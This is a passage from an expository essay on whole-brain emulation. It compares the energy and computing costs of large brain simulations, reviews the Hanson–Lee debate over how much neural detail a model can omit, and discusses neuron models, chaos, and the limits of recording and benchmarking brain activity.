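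Golosio and colleagues estimate that a patch of cortex this size can produce a billion synaptic events per second, where an event is one spike arriving at one synapse. A 500-watt server that just keeps pace with the patch would use half a microjoule per event. Lu and colleagues' model is hundreds of thousands of times larger, but its run comes to a similar figure, about 0.8 microjoules per event, on the same power assumption as before. Meier estimates that an event in the brain takes about 10^-14 joules, or 50 million times less than on the server.

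Neuromorphic hardware is designed to reduce this gap with circuits that work more like neurons. It stores the data for each group of neurons next to the circuits that update it, and sends messages mainly when neurons spike. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses and runs on about 70 milliwatts. That is 70 nanowatts per neuron, about 300 times as much as a human neuron uses.

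Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Intel rates it at up to 2,600 watts, or 2.3 microwatts per neuron, about 10,000 times the brain's power per neuron. Intel also claims it can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. At that speed, it would use about 500 times as much energy per neuron as the brain does for the same stretch of activity.

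Comparing neuron counts understates the energy these machines would need to emulate a brain, however, because Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and a human brain has at least 1,000. Holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, drawing two megawatts. The ratio of their energy use to a brain's would be about 100,000 at the brain's speed and 5,000 at Intel's claimed speed. Both ratios are far lower than the 14 million for GPUs, but they hold only if 780 machines could exchange spikes as easily as the chips inside one.

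### Why the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle

Fugaku performs 442 × 10^15 operations per second in the benchmark test. The mouse simulation reached about two percent of that rate on the nodes it used. On LineShine, Feng and colleagues reached 24 × 10^15 operations per second, or about one percent of the theoretical maximum.

The main reason is that the processors spend most of their time moving data, as Schons warned GPUs would. A spike arriving at a synapse requires about one addition. If the program has to read eight bytes to do it, an H100 could perform over 2,500 operations in the time the read takes. The target neurons' data is also scattered through memory, so the chip often fetches data it doesn't need.

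Memory can run out before computing power does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. One of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips could do the arithmetic, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to eight chips just to store its data. Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes to hold their whole-brain model. Those nodes have about 2.7 petabytes of memory in total, which is within Schons's estimate of one to three petabytes.

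When a model is spread over many chips, the chips have to exchange messages about which neurons have fired. On LineShine, the average message was 357 bytes, but a network link typically approaches full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. If sent separately, messages this short would use about four percent of a link's capacity. A typical process (one of the cooperating copies of the program) also had to send its spikes to 19,000 others.

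Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by using the brain's signal delays. A spike takes time to travel along a fibre, and in their model the average delay was 76 time steps. The program can therefore bundle messages that are going the same way and send many of them early, while the processors do other work. The whole simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard communication methods.

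When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, doubling the number of nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 reduced efficiency from 93 to 71 percent, because the processors no longer had enough computation to keep them busy while data moved between nodes. In Lu and colleagues' simulation, uneven wiring between neurons overloaded some connections between GPUs while others carried little traffic. They roughly halved the heaviest traffic by choosing more carefully which neurons to place on each GPU. Wang and Aimone explain that the Lu team's program also sent messages between groups of GPUs through a few bridges, rather than linking every GPU directly to every other.

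Recording a simulation's activity slows it down. Golosio and colleagues' random network ran about 20 percent faster when they stopped recording its spikes. Researchers who run a simulation because it lets them see every neuron therefore have to accept a slower run.

Future chips will help less than their arithmetic speeds suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of exchanging data between chips by 1.4. Over ten years, these rates would make arithmetic 243 times faster, reading memory 10 times faster and communication 5 times faster. Lu and colleagues' model would have to run 65 times faster than in their best test to match the brain's speed. Achieving this on the same number of chips would take about eight years of progress at the historical rate if arithmetic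 were the only limit, 18 years if reading memory were, and 25 if communication were. Better software could shorten all of these times, as it did on LineShine.

One way of saving memory is unlikely to work for emulations. The synapses in Feng and colleagues' model are random and never change, so instead of storing them, the program can recreate them each time a neuron fires by starting a random-number generator from the same seed. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 22 percent of the original. Golosio and colleagues note that Lu and colleagues' program doesn't store individual synapses either. An emulation of a particular person would have to store whatever makes that person's synapses different from a random draw, and update any synapse that changes with learning. It could therefore need more memory than these runs did, even with the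 same number of neurons and synapses.

### Fast runs and faithful models

A fast run shows how fast a computer can update a given number of variables. The same run would take about as long if many synapses had the wrong strength, provided the neurons fired about as often. Arkhipov told GeekWire that building a brain model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete ...". His simulated mouse cortex can't rewire its connections, lacks the chemical signals that adjust whole groups of neurons, and has only rough sensory input. He said that adding these properly would take much more data than anyone has. Thomas Nowotny, who develops brain simulation software at the University of Sussex, likewise distinguishes brain-sized simulations from simulations of the brain.

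Some checks in these papers test the program rather than the model. Lu and colleagues inserted a small test network into their simulation, and its spikes came at exactly the same times as on an ordinary processor. Making their one-millisecond time steps a thousand times shorter changed the neurons' voltages by about five percent over one second. Golosio and colleagues checked that the new version of their program produced firing statistics compatible with the old version's.

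Lu and colleagues compared their model with a real brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. At rest, the simulated and recorded signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the method repeatedly adjusts the model to follow the recorded signals, so a close match is expected.

In a harder test, the person looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. Lu and colleagues fitted the model's main visual input area to the recording, then let the activity spread through the rest of the model. The correlation between simulated and recorded activity averaged 0.53 across the brain and fell to 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings predicted from the simulated activity had a correlation of 0.575 with the person's actual ratings over 30 trials, accounting for about a third of the variation. This is some evidence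 that the large-scale wiring carries useful information. It is much weaker evidence about individual neurons, because each block of tissue in the model contains an average of 3.6 million of them.

The fMRI match also isn't evidence that the model needs 86 billion neurons. Lu and colleagues fitted its parameters on a network of 200 million neurons with 100 connections each, then drew the larger network's parameters from the same distributions. They report that networks of very different sizes produce highly consistent fMRI signals. If so, someone who wanted only those signals could use the smaller network, which has 430 times fewer neurons.

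## The dispute over how much of a brain can be left out

*Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* describes a model of a small piece of mouse cortex with 10,073 neurons, some with more than 700 compartments. A 64-node supercomputer took about two hours to simulate one second (S ≈ 7,200). The standard test patch of cortex has almost eight times as many neurons, but each is modeled as a point, and a single server can run it faster than real time.

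Most of that difference comes from what the modellers left out. Calculations of the computing power needed to model a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOPS, and each detail that a model can safely omit moves it towards the lower end. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that simpler models of brain cells also save work earlier, because they need less detailed scans. In 2011, Hanson debated the journalist Timothy B. Lee, mainly about how much detail can be omitted.

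### Specifications and insulated signals

Hanson had said in a podcast interview that people would one day scan brains and run them on computers. Lee replied with his contrast between evolved brains and designed machines. Set out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. To copy a system exactly, the copier has to know which details affect its behaviour.
2. A computer's designers wrote a specification that gives this information.
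3. Brains evolved without a specification, so modellers have to guess, and some of their guesses will be wrong.
4. Small errors in the model of each neuron will grow into large errors in the whole brain, as they do in a weather forecast.

Lee concluded that there is no reason to expect a functionally equivalent software copy of a brain. The TRS-80 example weakens the second and third premises, because testing revealed what the specification left out. His conclusion therefore depends mostly on the fourth.

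Hanson, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, answered with an argument about what brains are for:

1. A signal processor has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and its outputs.
2. It is also a physical object, with vastly more variables than its signals have.
3. If those other variables could easily disturb the signals, the device wouldn't work. A working signal processor must therefore insulate its signals from most of them.
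4. Natural selection shaped brains to process signals.

A pocket calculator gives the same answers in a cold room as in a warm one, although all its atoms move differently. If Hanson is right, a brain can likewise be described in terms of signals alone, and that description is far smaller than its full physical state. An emulation would need to model only how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and changes its own state. Hanson doesn't expect the weather to have such a description, because nothing has shaped it to process signals.

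Sandberg and Bostrom rely on a similar assumption, which they call scale separation: the larger, slower parts of a system follow rules that don't depend on the details of the smaller, faster parts. Physicists can predict the growth of a laser beam without following its atoms, but they can't do the same for turbulent water. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulating the brain is infeasible if it has no such separation at any scale. The consensus at their 2007 workshop was that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals in each compartment. The roadmap estimates that those two levels would require 10^18 and 10^25 FLOPS, so the computing power needed was uncertain by a factor of ten million even within the consensus range.

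### Implants, drugs and an evolved circuit

Hanson's main evidence was cochlear implants, which 200,000 people then had. An implant stimulates the hearing nerve at about 20 places, far fewer than a healthy ear does, yet many users can follow a conversation. Lee, in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, objected that engineers had built a different device to do the ear's job rather than copying the ear. They could do this because they had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals. Nobody understands the jobs of most brain regions that well. Hanson replied that emulators need good models only of each type of cell, and that neuroscientists already had them for some types.

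Cochlear implants are weak evidence for another reason. Users often need months of practice, so part of the success comes from the brain learning to interpret a poor signal. If every part of the brain were a rough copy, there would be no healthy brain to make that adjustment.

Hanson also points out that people continue to function after a blow to the head, or with drugs in their blood that interfere with signals between neurons. This suggests that thinking doesn't depend on the exact value of everything in the brain. But drugs also show that some variables do affect the signals. A tenth of a milligram of LSD can change what a person sees for hours, so a modeller can't safely ignore the receptors it acts on.

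Hanson also set a lower standard than many people would want. He was predicting that emulations would replace human workers, and thought emulations equivalent to brains on mild drugs would be good enough for that. Sandberg and Bostrom list filling a job and emulating an individual as separate criteria. An emulation of an individual has to resemble the original brain more than any other brain, and keep most of its memories and skills. A model could fill a job while leaving out details needed to emulate an individual.

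Evolution has also failed, in one known case, to insulate a signal processor from the physical details of its hardware. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used simulated evolution to design a circuit, on a reconfigurable chip, that could tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but it relied on parts of the chip that had no wired connection to its output, and it failed outside a narrow range of temperatures. An emulation that copied only the wiring would not have worked.

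This shows that Hanson's third premise doesn't always hold. But Thompson's circuit evolved on one chip under nearly constant conditions, whereas brains have to work through fevers, hunger and decades of growth and ageing. Selection under such varied conditions should favour insulating signals much more strongly, though it wouldn't favour insulating them from anything that stays constant.

### What protein folding turned out to show

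Lee's next example was protein folding. Biologists know which atoms a protein contains and much of the physics that governs them, but in 2011 they couldn't reliably calculate its folded shape. Lee noted that the general problem is believed to be NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. He thought computers were unlikely to solve it for an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes". He argued that, similarly, a perfect scan and a good understanding of neurons might not be enough to emulate a brain.

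Hanson answered that protein folding, like the weather, doesn't serve to process signals, so there was no reason to expect a simple description of it. One of Lee's readers pointed out that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and that typical cases can be much easier. Lee accepted this as an important caveat.

In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. It had learned from well over 100,000 known structures and from the ways related proteins differ between species. A prediction often takes only minutes, whereas simulating one millisecond of a protein's motion takes ten days on Anton 3. AlphaFold is this fast because it predicts the final shape without simulating how the protein folds.

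Lee's forecast was therefore wrong for most natural proteins. He was still right that knowing all the parts doesn't guarantee an efficient prediction, but his best example now shows that someone may find a shortcut anyway. The result is also a problem for Hanson's answer, because it shows that a process can have a shortcut without being a signal processor.

AlphaFold helps the case for emulation only up to a point. It predicts a protein's shape without reproducing the steps of folding, so it isn't an emulation. It also learned from a huge set of known structures, and nobody has thousands of brain scans matched with records of later behavior. A brain's output also depends on its history, while AlphaFold makes a single prediction for each protein sequence. Learning from examples is more promising for parts of the brain, such as single neurons, because researchers can generate as many examples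 as they like from a detailed model.

### How complicated one neuron is

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron, from a rat's cortex. The network received the same incoming spikes as the model and was trained to predict the outgoing spikes to the millisecond. It needed seven layers with 128 channels each, while one artificial unit was enough to imitate a simple integrate-and-fire neuron. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) gives the final result as five to eight layers.

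Most of the difference came from NMDA receptors, channels at synapses whose current depends on the local voltage. When several neighbouring synapses are active together, they can amplify one another and produce a spike within a branch. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a model of one type of human neuron could produce about 25 independent spikes of this kind at once, compared with 14 for its rat counterpart. A branch of the human cell could also respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a neuron that only adds up its inputs can't do. Inhibitory cells may also need to be modelled as more than a single point. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* argues that a common type, the fast-spiking basket cell, combines its inputs in two stages.

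The detail a model needs also depends on what it has to predict. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 study by Poirazi and Mel in which a model with only two layers could predict a pyramidal neuron's output. Studies of that period predicted average firing rates, which are much easier to match than the timing of each spike.

These results seem to support Lee, who doubted that anyone could reduce a neuron to a manageable model. But a network may need many layers because it is badly suited to the task. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same simulated cell with a model designed to work more like a neuron. It has a set of memory values, each fading at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network uses the incoming spikes and the current memory values to update those values. A second version first adds up the input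 from neighbouring synapses in groups, as a neuron's branch does.

The table compares the sizes of four models that predicted spikes about equally well. The last column assumes that each parameter takes two operations per millisecond and that each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain needs its own model of this size.

| Model of the same cell | Parameters | FLOPS for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
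| Beniaguev and colleagues' type of network | 10 million | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 4.6 × 10^19 |
| Spieler and colleagues' model | 53,000 | 9 × 10^18 |
| The same, with synapses grouped by branch | 8,000 | 1.4 × 10^18 |

The first figure is about the same as the 2 × 10^21 FLOPS implied by the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, so replacing compartments with a large network would save few operations. Beniaguev and colleagues still report that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model, perhaps partly because chips do this kind of arithmetic efficiently. The smallest model would cut operations by a factor of more than a thousand. The true saving could be larger, since most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each. It could also be smaller, since the simulated cell had 1,278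 input channels and many real pyramidal cells have several times as many synapses.

Spieler and colleagues also removed parts of their model to see which mattered. The model needed between 10 and 20 memory values to predict accurately, whereas Izhikevich's neuron has two variables and the integrate-and-fire neuron has one. It also did much worse when they simplified how it combined its inputs. These results support a middle position, that a model of a neuron needs to be much more complicated than a point but can be much simpler than equations for hundreds of compartments.

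Other researchers have started to use the method for whole circuits. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network to replace detailed neuron models that take too much computing to run in large numbers.

All of these networks learned from simulated cells, so they inherit any mistakes in the simulations. A high score for one cell can also hide many errors. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, Beniaguev and colleagues' network rated the right one as more likely 99.1 percent of the time. Turning such ratings into spikes requires a cut-off. In the test with the simple neuron, the researchers chose one that gave false alarms in 0.2 percent of the milliseconds without a spike. That is about two false spikes per second, while neurons in the brain probably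 average about one real spike per second. Many of the false spikes may be real ones predicted slightly too early or too late, but spike timing can matter. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which the order of two spikes less than five milliseconds apart determined whether a synapse strengthened or weakened.

### Wiring without chemistry

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of an adult fruit fly's brain that should have failed if neurons were as complicated as Lee feared. It used the brain's connectome and a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases, but it treated every neuron as the same very simple leaky integrate-and-fire unit. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and help start feeding. They confirmed some of these predictions by switching on the same neurons in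 living flies.

This is good evidence for Hanson, since the model omitted the shapes of the neurons, their different types of channel and nearly all their chemistry. But the feeding circuit is a favourable case because it has a clear input and output and a short path between them. A hungry fly also responds to sugar differently from a fed one, largely because chemical signals change how its neurons respond. A model with fixed wiring and no such signals can't reproduce that difference.

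These signals are called neuromodulators. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 in 2008, compared with about ten major neurotransmitters, and expected researchers to find more. Neuromodulators affect mood, learning and consciousness, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would probably need to model all of their interactions. Some neuromodulators spread well beyond the synapse that released them. Simulations suggest that other cells can detect dopamine up to 20 microns away, and nitric oxide, a gas, can travel 100 to 200 microns.

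Adding neuromodulators might not require much more computation. The human brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres, which is 1.4 billion cubes 100 microns wide. Tracking 200 substances in each cube takes 2.8 × 10^11 numbers. At ten operations per number, 100 times a second, this comes to 2.8 × 10^14 FLOPS, far less than 10^18. Using cubes ten microns wide would raise it to 2.8 × 10^17. (The roadmap gives the number of these smaller cubes as 1.4 × 10^18, but its formula gives 1.4 × 10^12.) The larger problem is finding out what each substance does to each type of cell.

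Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are a similar case. Neuroscientists used to think they only supported neurons, but glia can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and waves of calcium spread through networks of them. Sandberg and Bostrom rate it as "possible" that an emulation needs glia and "very likely" that it needs neuromodulators that are still unknown. If glia process information in fine detail, storing their state would take at least ten times as much memory. Computation would rise much less, because their calcium levels change over seconds rather than milliseconds.

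Leaving chemistry out of a brain model may save very little computing, because the details that need the most computing are the fast ones that exist in huge numbers, such as the voltage in every compartment. These also seem to be the details that learned models of neurons simplify best.

### Chaos and the brain's own noise

Lee's fourth premise, that small errors grow, is true of at least some model brains. In *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, Monteforte and Wolf (2010) simulated networks of thousands of neurons with about 100 random connections each. Excitation and inhibition nearly cancelled, so the neurons fired irregularly, as they do in the cortex. The researchers calculated how quickly nearly identical states of a network diverge.

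Their answer was that about one bit is lost per neuron per spike, a figure Sandberg used in his energy estimate. Losing a bit means the range of states the network could be in has doubled. Suppose someone measured every neuron to one part in a thousand, which takes about ten bits. If the neurons fired once a second, that information would run out within ten seconds. Measuring them to one part in a million would add only another ten seconds.

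This result depends on the neuron model. Monteforte and Wolf used theta neurons, which represent the unstable moment when a neuron starts to spike. In earlier studies of inhibitory networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, firing was also irregular, but tiny errors died out. A modeller who chose leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which take less computation, could therefore get realistic-looking activity with the wrong sensitivity to disturbance. Both human-scale runs, on GPUs and on LineShine, used integrate-and-fire neurons.

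Sandberg and Bostrom answer the problem of chaos with their softer standard, under which an emulation passes if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Synapses are unreliable, and random encounters between a few molecules can determine whether a gene switches on, so two runs of the same brain from the same state would also diverge.

Rounding errors easily meet this standard. A 16-bit number can represent voltages across a 100-millivolt range in steps of about 1.5 microvolts, while the roadmap puts the background noise in brain recordings at tens of microvolts.

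Errors that all go in the same direction are more dangerous. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs of equal average strength, and each varies randomly by 50 percent. The random variations mostly cancel, so the total varies by only 50/√1,000, or about 1.6 percent. If the model makes every synapse five percent too strong, the error in each one is a tenth of its noise, but the total is also five percent too high, which is about three times its noise. An error smaller than the noise at one level of detail can therefore be larger than the noise at the next level up. A small bias in how synapses learn could similarly build up over years.

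The noise standard also assumes that a computer can replace the brain's noise with random numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom think a good random-number generator would do. Scott Aaronson is less sure in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He imagines an intelligent computer that gets its unpredictability from a gerbil running around in a box. Replacing the gerbil with a random-number generator would not make the computer less intelligent. Aaronson argues that in a brain, it is much less obvious that the source of unpredictability is separate from the thinking. He raises a possibility but doesn't give evidence for it, and the roadmap rates it "very unlikely" that an emulation needs true randomness.

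### A typical continuation or an exact forecast

The noise standard requires only a typical continuation of a person, not an exact forecast, which chaos rules out. One of Lee's readers, Vilhelm S, agreed that an emulation would diverge from the original but didn't think this mattered much to someone deciding whether to be uploaded. He said he didn't care whether the simulation chose cornflakes or porridge three months later, as long as it kept enough of his characteristics. Lee told another reader that he had focused on prediction because Hanson had done so in the interview.

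This more modest goal changes the weather comparison. A climate model can produce realistic winters and summers even though it can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day in 2050. An error in its starting state only changes which days are wet, but an error in its rule for clouds can make every summer too hot. Similarly, an emulation with slightly wrong starting voltages could have the same personality as the original, though its days would go differently. An emulation that left out a neuromodulator might always be less anxious than the original, or slower to learn.

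Lee's fourth premise is therefore a good argument against exact forecasts, but it doesn't rule out a typical continuation. To rule that out, he would need to show that the details modellers leave out change what a person is usually like. The evidence from neurons and flies suggests that modellers can leave out a great deal of electrical detail, but it is much less informative about chemistry and about changes over months or years.

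Researchers could test an emulation by measuring how much a person's answers and choices vary from week to week, then checking whether the emulation differs from the person by more than that. This would work best if the person were alive. But mapping every synapse still requires a dead brain, so the researchers would have to rely on whatever they had recorded beforehand.

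## Whether the brain is hard enough to observe

The largest recordings of a mouse's brain cover about one neuron in 70 and are too slow to show individual spikes. The difficulty of observing a brain is a reason to want an emulation, but it is also the main obstacle to building one.

### What researchers can record

An electrode next to a neuron records its spikes directly, with millisecond precision. Modern probes have hundreds of recording sites or more, and researchers who insert several probes at once can follow up to a few thousand neurons in a mouse. But an electrode detects only the cells close to it, and each insertion damages tissue. Schons adds that it can be hard to tell which neuron produced which signal.

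Researchers can follow many more cells with a microscope. In calcium imaging, they alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when it binds calcium. Calcium rushes into a neuron when the neuron fires. With one common version of the protein, the glow takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half of full brightness and about 150 milliseconds to fade by half, so the flashes from spikes a few milliseconds apart run together. A newer version brightens within a few milliseconds but still takes about 40 to fade by half. The microscope is often slower than the protein, because it has to scan many cells in turn.

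Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond to the voltage across a cell's membrane, so it can show single spikes. These proteins work only in the membrane, which has far less room for them than the inside of the cell, and their signal is weak. Researchers therefore need strong light, which damages cells and usually limits a recording to minutes.

The table lists some of the larger recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues describe.

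| Method and animal | Neurons recorded at once | Share of the animal's neurons | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, human patients | about 100 | about a billionth | 10,000 or more |
| Calcium imaging, mouse | up to 1 million | 1.4% | 2 |
| Calcium imaging, worm | about 150 | 50% | 1.7 |
| Calcium imaging, larval zebrafish | about 80,000 | 80 to 90% | 1 |
| Voltage imaging, mouse | just over 300 | 0.0004% | 400 |
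| Voltage imaging, larval zebrafish | 25,000 to 33,000 | 25 to 33% | 200 |

The zebrafish results are so good because the larva is transparent and its brain is less than a millimetre long, though the voltage recording comes from a single fish. Most brains scatter light, which limits how deep microscopes can image. Two-photon microscopes, which use infrared light to image deeper, reach about 0.8 millimetres into the cortex, and three-photon microscopes reach about 1.3 millimetres. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high, and ethical objections to altering people's genes also rule out these methods in humans.

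In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that no method had captured more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. Schons wrote in 2026 that the record for an adult animal was still half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, recorded for a few minutes. The worm has only 302 neurons, but they are hard to record because its head swings quickly from side to side as it crawls and its body bends into shapes that tracking programs can't follow.

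Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The million-neuron mouse recording made two million per second, so a whole mouse brain would need 7,000 times as many and a human brain 8.6 million times as many. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every five years since the 1950s, and faster since optical methods arrived. If it doubled every five years, going from a million neurons to 86 billion would take about 80 years. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that this will ever happen, because the conflict between resolution and coverage seems fundamental to them.

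### What a model would make visible

A program can read any number it stores, so researchers could inspect every state variable in an emulation. They could also pause it, save its complete state, start many copies from that state and change one thing in some of them.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a particular neuron influences a mouse's choice between two arms of a maze. In a living mouse, they can silence the neuron with light and count how often the mouse turns left. But the mouse is never in exactly the same state twice, because it remembers the last trial and is a little less hungry. So they have to average over many trials that differ in ways they can't measure.

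With an emulated mouse, they could save the state half a second before the choice and start 2,000 copies from it, each with different random noise at its synapses. They would then silence the neuron in half of them. If 700 of the 1,000 untouched copies turned left but only 500 of the others did, the neuron must have influenced the choice, since chance would almost never produce such a large gap. They could then compare the copies to find where the effect spread. A single pair of copies wouldn't be enough, because in a chaotic brain, silencing almost any neuron could change the outcome of some runs.

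The simulation of a mouse's cortex on Fugaku gives a rough idea of the cost. At its speed and estimated power, 2,000 runs of one simulated second each would take almost 18 hours and use about $49,000 of electricity. Simulating a whole brain with a body and a maze would cost more.

Researchers have already done simpler experiments of this kind with Shiu's model of a fruit fly's brain. They silenced neurons in the model to see which ones were needed for feeding, then compared the results with those from living flies with the same neurons silenced. Across all their tests, 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. They also used the model to find a group of taste neurons that inhibit feeding, a role nobody had known about.

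### Too small and too fast, but not too large

The brain's size is not a separate reason to emulate it. Astronomers can't watch a galaxy turn, but a human brain fits inside a scanner that can image all of it every few seconds, and many of the events people want to study, such as a decision or a sentence, last less than a minute.

Even a high-resolution fMRI scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre, and the blood-oxygen signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. The parts that carry out the brain's computation are too small, too fast and too numerous to follow. In this respect a brain is more like a protein than a galaxy, and simulating it wouldn't save time or energy.

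But some changes in the brain are slow. Spikes last about a millisecond and ageing takes decades, a range of about 12 powers of ten. A model that simulated 40 years in a week would be very useful for studying ageing, but it would have to run about 2,000 times faster than the brain. Lu and colleagues' human-scale simulation ran at best 65 times slower than the brain. To avoid simulating every spike, modellers would need a coarse rule for how years of activity change a brain, and nobody has found one.

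### Why a recording can fit several models

A modeller has to choose values for the strength of each synapse and the properties of each cell. Recordings can help, but very different values may fit the same recording.

Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and C's voltage rises by

a × (activity of A) + b × (activity of B)

where a and b are the strengths of the two connections. A and B always fire together, because they receive the same input. Each time they fire, C's voltage rises by 10 millivolts. A model with a = 10 and b = 0 reproduces this recording perfectly. So does a model with a = 5 and b = 5, or one with a = 0 and b = 10. A longer recording doesn't help, because it shows only that a and b add up to 10. But if an injury kills A, the three models predict rises of 0, 5 and 10 millivolts.

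Some ambiguity doesn't matter. In a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, doubling both the strength of every input and the gap between the resting voltage and the threshold doesn't change when the neuron spikes, whatever the input. A modeller who wants only the spikes can therefore use either version. The choice between a and b matters because those models predict different behaviour in situations that the recording didn't include, and researchers want an emulation mainly for such situations.

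A connectome would remove some of the ambiguity. If it showed no synapse from B to C, then b would be 0 and a would have to be 10. If it showed synapses from both A and B, the modeller would still have to estimate their strengths. Electron microscope images show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry, such as which receptors it has, and they don't show which channels are in the cell's membrane.

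Biologists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but it still doesn't fully explain how signals travel. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how one neuron affected another in 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

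BAAIWorm, a 2024 worm model, shows how modellers deal with missing measurements. It has 136 neurons, and its builders checked the electrical behaviour of five representative cells against recordings. They used an optimisation program to find synapse properties that reproduced the network's recorded activity, without strictly requiring each synapse to match its known chemistry. The simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag. But since many sets of synapses might produce similar activity, reproducing the recorded activity is weak evidence that any particular synapse has the right strength, or even that it excites rather than inhibits.

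### Predicting the activity of a fish's brain

Modellers can test a model on activity they didn't use to build it. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) sets up such a test for almost the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. Its data cover 71,721 neurons, recorded for two hours by calcium imaging at one frame every 0.9 seconds. The fish had its head fixed in place but could move its tail in response to nine kinds of visual display, such as moving stripes or alternating light and dark.

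A model in this test receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and has to predict the next 30 seconds. Its score is the average size of its errors:

error = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity|

over all the neurons and many starting times. Lueckmann and colleagues compared several machine-learning models with two simple guesses. One guess is that each neuron will continue at its recent average. The other is that it will respond as it usually did at the same point in a repeated display.

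The models mostly beat both guesses. But when given four seconds of activity and predicting 30 seconds ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat the guess based on the display. With four minutes of activity, the models did better at long range, and four of the five types had very similar scores. One of those four predicts each neuron's activity only from that neuron's own past. Such a model can't be an emulation of a brain, since its neurons don't affect one another. Matching the other models' scores is therefore poor evidence that a model has captured how the brain works.

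The score could also penalise a good emulation. Imagine a neuron that is active (1) in 40 percent of frames and silent (0) in the rest, at unpredictable moments. A model that always predicts silence has an average error of 0.4, while a model that makes the neuron active in 40 percent of frames, but at its own random moments, has an average error of 0.48. The second model gets the worse score even though it gives a typical continuation of the neuron's activity, which is all that Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard requires. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is limited and suggest adding others that check whether the predicted activity looks realistic. They also point out that nobody knows how much of the error comes from the brain's own randomness, or therefore how close the models are to the best possible score.

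Even this recording is far too short to determine the connections. A simple model in which each neuron's next value depends on the current value of every neuron has 71,721², or 5.1 billion, connection strengths to set. The recording has 7,879 frames, or about 565 million values. That leaves nine unknown strengths for every measurement, so infinitely many sets of strengths could fit the recording perfectly.

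The team also imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Its connectome would rule out most of those connections, and modellers could then test whether adding the real wiring improves the predictions. Schons wrote that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

### Building a model without a complete recording

A simulation can reveal things nobody can observe if the facts needed to build it are easier to obtain than the facts it is meant to provide. Researchers emulating a brain want to see the activity of every neuron over time. To build the model, they need the brain's wiring, the properties of its cells and a plausible starting state, much of which they can get without recording the whole brain at work.

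Researchers map the brain's structure after death, so they don't have to keep an animal still or protect it from bright light, and they can slice the tissue to image it at any depth. In expansion microscopy, they soak the tissue in a gel that swells and enlarges it up to about 20 times, so that an ordinary light microscope can show synapses. They can also stain particular proteins to show some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can now distinguish about 20 proteins in expanded tissue, but that staining would have to become orders of magnitude faster to do this for a whole mouse brain.

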